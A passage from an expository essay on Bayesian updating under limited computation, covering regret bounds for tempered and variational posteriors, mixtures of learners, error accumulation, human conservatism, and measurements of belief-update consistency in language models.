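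Now suppose she starts with even odds and uses a tempered posterior with η = ½. A report of "same" changes her odds on a match to 3:1 instead of 9:1, so her credence is 0.75. Whichever report she hears, her credence that the witness was right falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The bookmaker sells her a £1 ticket on the witness being right for £0.90 before the report, buys it back for £0.75 afterwards, and makes £0.15 for certain.

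But her regret is at most ln(1/wᵢ)/η, which is 2 ln 2 or about 1.39 nats, no matter how many reports she hears. The proof reuses W from the argument about exponential weights. In each round, the weighted average of the square roots of the likelihoods is at most the square root of the likelihoods' weighted average, so ln W falls by at least half her log loss.

She could avoid losing to the bookmaker by treating the witness as only 75% reliable from the start. But if the witness is right 90% of the time, she would predict the reports worse. Even after learning whether the coins match, she would lose an extra 0.07 nats per report on average, or more than 700 nats over 10,000 reports.

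The regret bound is also much easier to calculate than to achieve when there are many hypotheses. If the agent considers every way that a thousand coins can land, the bound is only 1,000 ln 2, or 693 nats. To achieve it by updating each hypothesis separately, she would have to maintain 2^1000 weights.

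## How much regret do approximate updates add?

An agent who can't maintain 2^1000 weights has to replace the exact posterior with a smaller approximation after each report. The proof of the regret guarantee then no longer applies.

### Where the proof breaks

Let W_t be the probability the agent initially assigned to the first t outcomes. The proof relies on the product of her predictions being W_T. This holds if she conditions, because each prediction is then W_t / W_{t−1} and the intermediate terms cancel.

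Now suppose she predicts with approximate posteriors. Let r_t be the logarithm of the exact prediction for outcome t divided by her own. Her total log loss is

−ln W_T + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

The old bound still covers the first term. The other terms are the regret that approximation adds, and the proof does not bound their sum. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues point out that the errors can accumulate until the bound is useless.

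Whether approximate updates add regret depends on the approximation. Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time reports ten times on whether the same two coins match, and says "same" every time. Then someone uncovers one of the coins, X, which is tails. The table compares three agents. The second treats the coins as independent and gives each its exact credence, which is always 0.5 before X is uncovered. The third uses streaming variational updates and has settled on heads.

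| Agent | Log loss on the ten reports | Log loss on X |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| Independent coins, each at its exact credence | 6.93 | 0.69 |
| Streaming variational, settled on heads | 2.13 | 20.66 |

The second agent discards the link between the coins after every report, so she never learns anything from the witness. Each further report of "same" adds 0.59 nats to her regret against the hypothesis that the coins match. The third agent predicts the reports almost as well as exact conditioning does. Her extra loss on the reports levels off at 0.39 nats, because a witness who only compares the coins says "same" as often for two tails as for two heads. But each report also raises her log odds on heads by up to 2.2, which increases her loss when she sees X.

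### Two updates with a guarantee

In 2019 Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues proved regret bounds for some online variational updates using a different method, from the theory of convex optimisation. A list of numbers μ, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, describes the agent's approximation q_μ. In each round she computes g_t, the gradient of her expected loss with respect to μ at her current μ_t. This gradient measures how a small change in each number would have changed that loss.

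*Sequential variational approximation* chooses the next μ to minimise

μ · (g₁ + … + g_t) + D(q_μ‖prior)/η.

*Streaming variational Bayes* chooses it to minimise

μ · g_t + D(q_μ‖q_{μ_t})/η.

Both methods replace the expected loss with a linear approximation, so the agent can discard each observation after computing its gradient. The sequential method keeps a running sum of gradients and penalizes distance from the original prior, while the streaming method penalizes distance from the previous approximation. For normal distributions that treat the parameters as independent, the sequential method moves each mean by η times the *prior* variance times the gradient. The streaming method uses the *current* variance, so an agent who has become more certain takes smaller steps.

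The bounds require the expected loss to be convex in μ, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The expected loss must also be Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving μ by one unit changes it by at most L. Both conditions hold for normal approximations if the loss for each parameter value is itself convex and Lipschitz.

For the sequential method, the agent's total loss is then at most

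(expected total loss under q_μ) + ηL²T/α + D(q_μ‖prior)/η

for every q_μ in her family, where α measures how sharply relative entropy curves. The bound for exact exponential weights has the same form, with ηB²T/8 as the middle term if losses lie between 0 and B. But exact weights compete with every distribution over the parameters. The sequential method competes only with members of the family, which may all predict badly.

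The theorem for the streaming method covers only normal approximations with independent parameters. It bounds the regret against the best single parameter value by

DL√(2T).

Here D is a plain number that measures the size of the allowed region: D² is the largest value that the squared distance between two means plus the squared length of the list of standard deviations can take. If the expected loss also curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative H, the bound falls to

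L²(1 + ln T)/H.

For example, suppose there is one parameter, its mean is between −1 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 1, L = 2, and H = 1. After 10,000 rounds, the first bound is 632 and the second is 41.

These theorems don't cover the coin example because its expected loss isn't convex. On a report of "same", an agent certain of two heads or of two tails has an expected loss of 0.105. Halfway between them, with both coins at 0.5, the expected loss is 1.204, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

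Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues also ran experiments on six datasets. Four were classification tasks: one artificial, two medical, and one on forest cover with 581,012 observations. The other two involved predicting house prices, one with a linear model and one with a small neural network. They compared both methods with two kinds of gradient descent and with *natural-gradient variational inference*, which penalises distance from the prior and from the previous approximation, and so gives old data less and less weight. Natural-gradient variational inference converged fastest on every dataset, although they had no regret bound for it. The average losses also approached that of the best fixed parameter on the neural network, where the loss is not convex, which suggests that convexity is not always necessary.

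These results are weak evidence about which method is best, because the learning rates were untuned and followed different schedules. The experimenters also shuffled the data, while the theorems allow an opponent to choose its order.

### Do the beliefs help?

The theorems bound the loss when the agent makes one prediction per round using the mean of her approximate posterior. They don't show that her standard deviations are right. An agent who claims to know a parameter to within 0.001 when her error is 0.5 can satisfy the same bound as an agent who reports her uncertainty accurately.

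In the streaming theorem, the agent's uncertainty affects the update even less than the formula suggests. The formula multiplies the learning rate by the current variance, but the proof sets the learning rate to D√2/(L√t) divided by that variance, so the two cancel. The mean moves by D√2/(L√t) times the gradient, and her uncertainty affects this step only because she averages the loss over her distribution before taking the gradient.

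An algorithm with no beliefs can do as well. In *online gradient descent*, a learner keeps a single estimate and moves it a short way against the gradient of each loss. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues bound the regret of gradient descent on the expected loss, and their bound also covers online gradient descent if we fix the standard deviations at zero. With the best learning rate, the bound is 2L√T times the distance from the starting estimate to the best one. In the example above, a learner who starts at 0 has a bound of 400, lower than the streaming method's 632.

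For squared loss, the match can be exact. Jun and Ohn observe that the expected squared loss is the squared error of the mean plus a variance term that doesn't depend on the mean. Gradient descent on the expected loss therefore makes the same point predictions as plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. So these bounds are a reason to think that variational updates do little harm to point predictions, but not a reason for an agent to maintain a distribution unless she needs it for something else, such as setting prices for bets.

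### Combining several approximate learners

Jun and Ohn treat whole learners as the hypotheses. Each of K learners runs its own exact or approximate update, with its own prior, learning rate and family of distributions, and the agent mixes their distributions using exponential weights. The proof does not require convexity because it does not depend on how the learners work.

As when she mixes learning rates, the price depends on the score, and average loss again costs order √(T ln K) when losses are bounded. The cheaper option is the *annealed* score, which with log loss and γ = 1 is simply the log loss of a learner's predictions:

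−(1/γ) ln(average of exp(−γ × loss)),

where the average is over the learner's distribution. When the learners don't share weight after each round, the extra regret is then at most (ln K)/γ. The terms cancel again at this level, since the exponential of −γ times the mixture's score is exactly the weighted average of the same quantity for the learners. With log loss and γ = 1, eight learners cost at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats, however long the agent goes on.

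In the coin example, mixing two streaming learners removes most of the extra loss. One learner settles on heads and the other on tails. Both predict the reports equally well, so they keep equal weights, and the mixture assigns heads a credence of 0.5 for X. Its total log loss on the ten reports and X is 2.82, compared with 2.44 for exact conditioning and 22.79 for the learner that settled on heads.

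But the guarantee is relative to the best learner on the list, so it doesn't help if all the learners predict badly. The list can also become too long. With 500 separate pairs of coins, there are 2^500 ways to settle on heads or tails for each pair. Mixing a learner for each way would add at most 347 nats of regret, but nobody could run that many learners. The agent would have to notice that she can mix two learners for each pair separately.

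Jun and Ohn tested the method on six benchmark datasets, with eight learning rates for each type of learner. The best learning rate varied across datasets, and the mixtures stayed close to the best learner with no advance information about which it was. On several datasets, the mixture of streaming learners had a lower average loss than any of its members.

The score also affects how uncertain the mixture is. In another experiment, every outcome was close to either 2 or −2, and five learners each estimated a single central value. An estimate of 0 is always wrong by about 2. The average squared loss of a learner at 0 is about 4 plus its variance, so a smaller variance always gives a better score. With γ = 1, the annealed score falls from about 4 for a learner with no variance to 1.9 for one with a variance of 1. Over 6,000 rounds, the mixture that used average loss ended up with very little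 uncertainty, while the one that used the annealed score kept much more. When the model was correct, scoring the learners by their point predictions gave the lowest regret for point predictions but a poor predictive distribution.

### How quickly must the errors shrink?

Most regret bounds for approximate posteriors have been of order √T, including those in Alquier's 2021 extension of the variational results to other measures of distance. Exact conditioning often has regret of order ln T. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (August 2026) shows when an approximation can keep the ln T rate.

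The theorem uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Let ε_t be the typical distance from the exact posterior to the best parameter value after t rounds, and α_t the typical distance from the approximation to the exact posterior. The approximation's expected regret is at most that of exact conditioning plus a constant times

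Σ (ε_t α_t + α_t²).

Expected loss is flat at the best parameter value, so a small error there adds little regret. The same approximation error therefore adds less regret as the exact posterior concentrates around that value.

Suppose ε_t shrinks like 1/√t, as it does in many models with a fixed number of parameters. If α_t shrinks at the same rate, each term of the sum is 2/t, and the sum is about 20 after 10,000 rounds and 29 after a million. If α_t stays at 0.1 instead, the sum is about 120 after 10,000 rounds and 10,200 after a million.

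This result assumes that the data come from a random process with a single, fixed best parameter value, so it does not cover outcomes chosen by an opponent. The general theorem allows losses that aren't convex, but the posterior must concentrate on a single value. If the reports leave the posterior split between two heads and two tails, ε_t never shrinks. Someone also has to show that α_t is small, and the proof of logarithmic regret for a practical sampler does assume a strongly convex loss.

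One of the paper's examples can be described using infinitely many coins with unknown biases. In each round someone tosses one of them, choosing coin j with a probability that falls like 1/j². The rarer coins are closer to fair, at a rate the agent knows. She tracks only the first m coins and leaves the rest at their priors. For one such rate, exact conditioning has regret of order T^(1/5) after T tosses, which is the best worst-case order any method can achieve on this problem. The truncated agent matches it if m is also of order T^(1/5). Ignoring constants, she has to remember about six coins after 10,000 tosses, while an exact agent would have to remember about a hundred.

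Approximation can save even more time in *Gaussian process regression*, a method for learning an unknown curve. Exact updating takes about T³ steps over T rounds. A variational approximation that tracks only a few features of the curve takes about T^1.4 steps if the curve has one input and is smooth enough, again with the same order of regret. Over 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 400,000 steps instead of a trillion. The agent must know in advance how smooth the curve is, which features to track and how many rounds there will be. The relative entropy from her approximation to the exact posterior may not shrink to zero, and the available bound on it may even grow. Regret can stay at the same order because it depends on how far the approximation moves probability, and the same relative entropy corresponds to a shorter distance as the posterior narrows.

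None of these agents carries error from one round to the next. The sampler starts afresh each round using all the past data, the agent with many coins keeps exact counts for the coins she tracks, and the Gaussian process agent keeps exact totals. A streaming agent, however, can carry error forward. Lee and others have recently built a method that takes observations one at a time and still ends up with an accurate posterior, but like the earlier theorem for batches, their result mainly concerns the final posterior.

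### When the world forgets

A streaming agent's errors can also fade because the system she is tracking changes. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller 2013, first published in 1998) studies an agent who tracks such a system. At each step she works out how the system may have changed, conditions on a new observation, and replaces the result with a simpler distribution.

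Their theorem depends on the system's *mixing rate* γ. Take two different starting states and compare the probabilities of where each leads in one step. For every possible next state, keep the smaller of the two probabilities, and add these up. The mixing rate is the lowest total for any pair of starting states. Boyen and Koller proved that one step of change multiplies the relative entropy between two distributions by at most 1 − γ. Conditioning on an observation doesn't increase it on average. So if each simplification adds at most ε, the expected error never exceeds

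ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ.

Suppose an agent tracks only whether two coins match, and between reports someone turns one of them over with probability 5%. A matching pair still matches at the next report with probability 0.95, and a mismatched pair matches with probability 0.05. The overlap between these two distributions is 0.05 + 0.05, so γ = 0.1. To save memory, the agent rounds her credences, never lowering one by more than 1% of its value, which adds at most about 0.01 nats each time.

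| Number of reports | Limit on expected error, coin sometimes turned over | Limit on expected error, coins left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 100 |

If nobody touches the coins, γ is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the accumulated error, which can in fact grow forever. After ten reports of "same", the relative entropy from the exact posterior to the approximation held by the agent who settled on heads is about 20 nats, and it keeps growing.

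Regret can also keep growing even when the error is bounded. The expected extra log loss on each report is at most the relative entropy between the exact and approximate beliefs. If that is limited to 0.1 nats per report, the agent could lose up to 1,000 nats more than exact conditioning over 10,000 reports. This is an average over the reports her model predicts. After a very improbable series, her error may be much larger, though it will then tend to shrink.

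For systems with many parts, the basic theorem's limit on the error is almost useless. If twenty coins each turn over with probability 5%, the mixing rate of the whole system is at most one ten-millionth. But Boyen and Koller showed that if the coins change independently and the agent's approximation treats them as independent, γ is again 0.1, even if the exact posterior links all the coins. The guaranteed rate falls quickly when the parts influence one another. If each part has a mixing rate of at least 0.1, depends on at most two others and influences at most two, the guaranteed rate is (0.1/2)² = 0.0025, and the limit on the error is 400ε.

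Treating variables as independent helps old errors fade but can make each new one larger. The second agent in the first table used this simplification, which Boyen and Koller recommend, and lost everything the witness had told her. They advise keeping strongly linked variables in the same group. On models of a water purification plant and of motorway traffic, their method was orders of magnitude faster than exact inference and only slightly less accurate.

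### Regret against computing time

Achieving low regret takes a minimum amount of computation, even for an agent who may choose any method. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied an agent with N hypotheses and losses between 0 and 1. In one step, she can look up any hypothesis's loss on any outcome, or use a much stronger tool, an *optimisation oracle*, to find the best hypothesis for any weighted list of outcomes.

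They proved that even with the oracle, she needs a total time of order √N to guarantee an average regret below ½, compared with order N without it. For a thousand coins, the oracle reduces 2^1000 steps to 2^500, which is still far too many to run. The bound counts steps in a setting where these look-ups are her only source of information about the losses, so it doesn't assume P ≠ NP or the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

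Hazan and Koren also found an algorithm that reaches the limit, up to logarithmic factors. It needs more data than exponential weights but far less computing. Suppose there are thirty coins, so N is about a billion, and the agent wants an average regret of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms for the oracle method, the comparison is:

| | Rounds needed | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1,040 | 1.1 trillion |
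| Optimisation oracle | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |

An agent who receives one report a day would prefer exponential weights if she could compute them. If a thousand reports arrive every second, the oracle method reaches the target in about an hour.

The difficulty comes from allowing any sequence of outcomes and any pattern of losses. If the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an agent with the oracle needs on the order of ln N examples and ln N total time. For a thousand coins, ln N is about 700, ignoring constants. If the losses are linear or convex, there are often methods whose total time is polynomial in ln N, even when an opponent picks the outcomes. For losses that are Lipschitz but otherwise unrestricted, Hazan and Koren show that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even with the oracle. Convexity therefore does more in the variational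 theorems than simplify the proofs. A fast variational update can't have a regret guarantee that covers all Lipschitz losses, so a guarantee for neural networks would need further assumptions about the network or the data.

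## What is the best update when computation has a price?

Hazan and Koren's theorem sets a minimum on the computing that low regret takes. An agent who can afford more than the minimum still has to decide how much a better update is worth to her. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, treat this as a trade-off between two relative entropies. Their agent wants to get as close as possible to the exact posterior but pays for moving away from her prior, so she chooses the distribution Q that minimises

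D(Q‖posterior) + λ D(Q‖prior).

A nat of change is worth making only if it brings the agent at least λ nats closer to the posterior. A more efficient algorithm lowers λ, and when λ is zero the agent updates by exact conditioning.

Combining the logarithms turns the cost into

(1 + λ) Σ Q(w) ln( Q(w) / G(w) ),

where G(w) = posterior(w)^(1/(1+λ)) × prior(w)^(λ/(1+λ)).

G is a weighted geometric average of the posterior and the prior, and the cost is lowest when Q is G rescaled to add up to 1. Since the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, the two powers of the prior add up to 1, which leaves

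Q(w) = prior(w) × likelihood(w)^(1/(1+λ)) / Z,

where Z does the rescaling. The price of computation weakens the evidence and leaves the prior at full strength. After one report of "same", the agent multiplies her odds on a match by 9^(1/(1+λ)) instead of 9:

| λ | Power on the likelihood | Credence in a match | D(Q‖posterior) | D(Q‖prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.035 | 0.210 |
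| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.397 | 0.006 |

With λ = 1, moving to 0.75 costs 0.22 in total. Conditioning would cost 0.37, and ignoring the witness 0.51.

This is a tempered posterior with learning rate 1/(1+λ), but the reason for tempering is new. Grünwald and van Ommen lower the learning rate because all the agent's hypotheses may be false. The agent here may have a perfect model of the witness and still discount the report, because using it in full takes too much computation. If λ stays constant, her updates are still order independent but no longer have the martingale property. At λ = 1 her learning rate is ½, so the bookmaker can make the same £0.15 from her as from the earlier agent with that rate.

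### Does the rule save any computing?

The update formula is no easier to compute than conditioning. If the witness reports that some logical formula is true and λ = 1, the likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 9, but anyone who knows the agent's new credence can still calculate the logical formula's exact number of solutions, as when she conditions.

Zhu and colleagues propose that the rule describes the beliefs that limited agents reach, whatever algorithm they run, provided that more computing moves them further from the prior. A Markov chain sampler that starts from the prior and stops early fits this description fairly well, but other methods don't. The mean-field update raised the credence in heads on X to 0.75, although the prior and the posterior both put it at 0.5, and no value of λ produces that result. An agent who keeps a single run from a rejection sampler and treats it as the answer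 overreacts by becoming certain of something.

The rule's output also depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. The table describes worlds by the coins alone. If her worlds also specify what the witness said, the exact posterior gives zero to every world with the report "different", so any Q that doesn't do the same has an infinite cost. The prior and posterior have the same proportions among the remaining worlds, and so does their geometric average. She therefore moves to 0.9 whatever the price of computation. To get conservative answers from the rule, a modeller has to assume that hearing the report takes no computation and that only working out what it implies about the coins does.

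Penalties on computation other than relative entropy are possible, and Zhu and colleagues concede that relative entropy may be the wrong one. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* studies agents who estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses. They overestimate small probabilities on average if the penalty is on precision, and underestimate them if it is on unpredictability.

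### Under-reaction in people

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people often move too little on new evidence, which they call conservatism. In the classic experiment, the experimenter picks one of two bags, one with mostly red poker chips and one with mostly blue. She draws chips from it, putting each one back, and participants say how likely it is that she picked the red bag. Each chip plays the part of a witness's report. Researchers then fit the answers to

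new log odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × old log odds.

An agent who conditions has α = β = 1. The computation-limited rule also predicts β = 1, but with α between 0 and 1.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on data from a 2019 meta-analysis by Daniel Benjamin. They first averaged the published regressions, which came from eight papers, and then ran their own regressions on 127 observations from four papers in which participants had updated repeatedly:

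| | α (95% interval) | β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Published regressions | 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.91) |
| New regressions | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.36) | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) |

These values of α correspond to λ values of about 1.1 and 2.0. After the witness says "same", someone with a λ of 1.1 would move to 0.74, and someone with a λ of 2.0 would move to 0.67. The prediction about β fits the data less well because the first interval excludes 1, but people clearly discount the evidence much more than the prior.

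The weight on evidence also falls when the evidence is stronger or there is more of it. A constant λ can't explain this, because it raises every likelihood to the same power, but a fixed limit on the size of each update can. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the same formula for an agent with limited capacity, with λ set to whatever value keeps her within the limit. Suppose no single update can move her credences about the coins by more than 0.1 nats. After one report of "same" she reaches 0.72, which corresponds to an α of 0.43. If she hears two such reports at once, she can still only reach 0.72, so α is 0.21. But if she hears them one at a time, the second update takes her from 0.72 to 0.90. A limit on each update therefore explains more of the data than a constant λ, but it makes her final credence depend on how the evidence is divided up.

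Zhu and colleagues varied the cost of computation only in simulation. They lowered it across eight age groups, in equal steps from 1 for preschool children to 0.1 for adults, with evidence worth either 0.8 or 1.6 bits. The simulated share of Bayesian answers rose with age, as it had in two earlier studies of children. This is weak support, because they chose costs that fell with age and nobody had measured them. A better experiment would give the same adults different time limits and test whether α changed.

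Conservatism has other explanations too. People may misjudge the likelihoods, avoid extreme answers, or doubt that the experimenter has described the bags correctly. An α below 1 is consistent with all of these. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), a longer version of the work accepted by *Psychological Review*, adds that the theory's predictions agree with those of several models of the mental process.

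The rule cannot explain some errors, however heavily it penalizes computation, because it can weaken evidence or the alternatives to a prior but cannot make someone update in the wrong direction. For example, people judge the smaller of two equally heavy objects to be heavier, even though larger things usually weigh more. The textbook explains some biases of this kind by how the brain encodes magnitudes, which is unrelated to the computation that updating requires.

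### Is a cheap update a rational one?

Levy argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that people's beliefs would not be rational merely because they came as close to conditioning as their computing power allows. Bayesian epistemologists require exact agreement with Bayes' rule, and a process that only approximates it can produce textbook fallacies.

Levy's main example is intuitive physics. According to one well-known model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running rough simulations in their heads, and their answers fit a version of the model with only three to seven runs. But in a 2020 experiment by Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, people committed the conjunction fallacy. They rated some combinations of events, such as the tower falling and the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones, as more probable than the tower falling.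 Defenders of the model suggest that people save effort by simulating only part of the scene. Levy replies that this is still a fallacy, even if saving effort explains why people commit it.

He also doubts that "approximation" is the right word. When a physicist approximates, she deliberately takes a shortcut, uses a method that can get as close to the right answer as she likes, or does both. Modellers rarely think that people take these shortcuts deliberately, and a physicist would not accept a simulation with five runs.

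Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a different standard, based on the idea of bounded optimality from artificial intelligence. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, even if the machine can't run any program that conditions exactly. Lieder and Griffiths apply the standard to the mind, asking which way of thinking makes the best use of limited time and computing power. Thomas Icard has developed a similar approach called boundedly rational analysis.

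Levy thinks this changes his question from one about epistemic rationality, which concerns what the evidence supports, to one about instrumental rationality, which concerns how best to use limited resources to achieve one's goals. He is willing to judge everyday thinking by a more forgiving standard, but wants to keep the exact one for science and as the benchmark for other standards.

The two sides can agree on everything in the coin example. With λ = 1, the agent moves to 0.75. Her expected Brier penalty under the exact posterior is 0.1125, compared with 0.09 for an agent who conditions. The report supports 0.9, so Levy is right that 0.75 is a mistake about the evidence. Whether the agent should have done the extra work depends on what else she could have done with the time, and the resource-rational standard applies to that question.

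The harder problem for resource-rational analysis is to find λ, the price of computation. Researchers can't infer λ from people's under-reaction and then use it to show that the under-reaction was optimal, because every α between 0 and 1 is optimal for some λ. They need to measure λ separately, for example from how long people take.

### Measurements on language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared changes in models' log odds with the changes implied by the models' own likelihoods. In ten models from five families, none with more than 15 billion parameters, the slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, similar to α in people. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the martingale property in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama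 4 Maverick, as they reasoned step by step. In 51 of 54 set-ups, higher credences tended to rise more, which the property rules out. On forecasting questions, larger violations were associated with worse Brier scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Newer models have since superseded all the models tested in these papers.

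The order of the evidence also matters. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), shuffling the same medical evidence changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that a piece of evidence moved Qwen3's stated credence further if it came first of ten items, though less so when the model reasoned before answering. Reasoning made a much bigger difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which gave models a prior over invented protein classes and the information needed to work out how probable each experimental result was. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and when they could run code they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.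 So the failures of older models are a poor guide to what current ones can compute. But a forecaster has to supply the prior and the likelihoods herself, and exact arithmetic doesn't make those consistent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models logically related questions about future events and calculated how much a bookmaker could win from the answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, since superseded, failed the simplest check on 58% of the pairs built from prediction-market questions, giving an event and its negation probabilities at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6. Across forecasters, violations of P(A)P(B|A) = P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on those questions, although some other checks were poor predictors of it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put 14 overlapping questions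 about a stock's next daily return to 15 models, each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per £1 staked ranged from 0.2p against GPT-OSS-120B to 20p against Mistral Small 3.2, and the models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Removing the inconsistency doesn't automatically improve the forecasts. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, and when Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to satisfy particular checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, instead trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This cut the inconsistency of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, also since superseded, by 82% to 90% and improved its Brier score by 9.3%.
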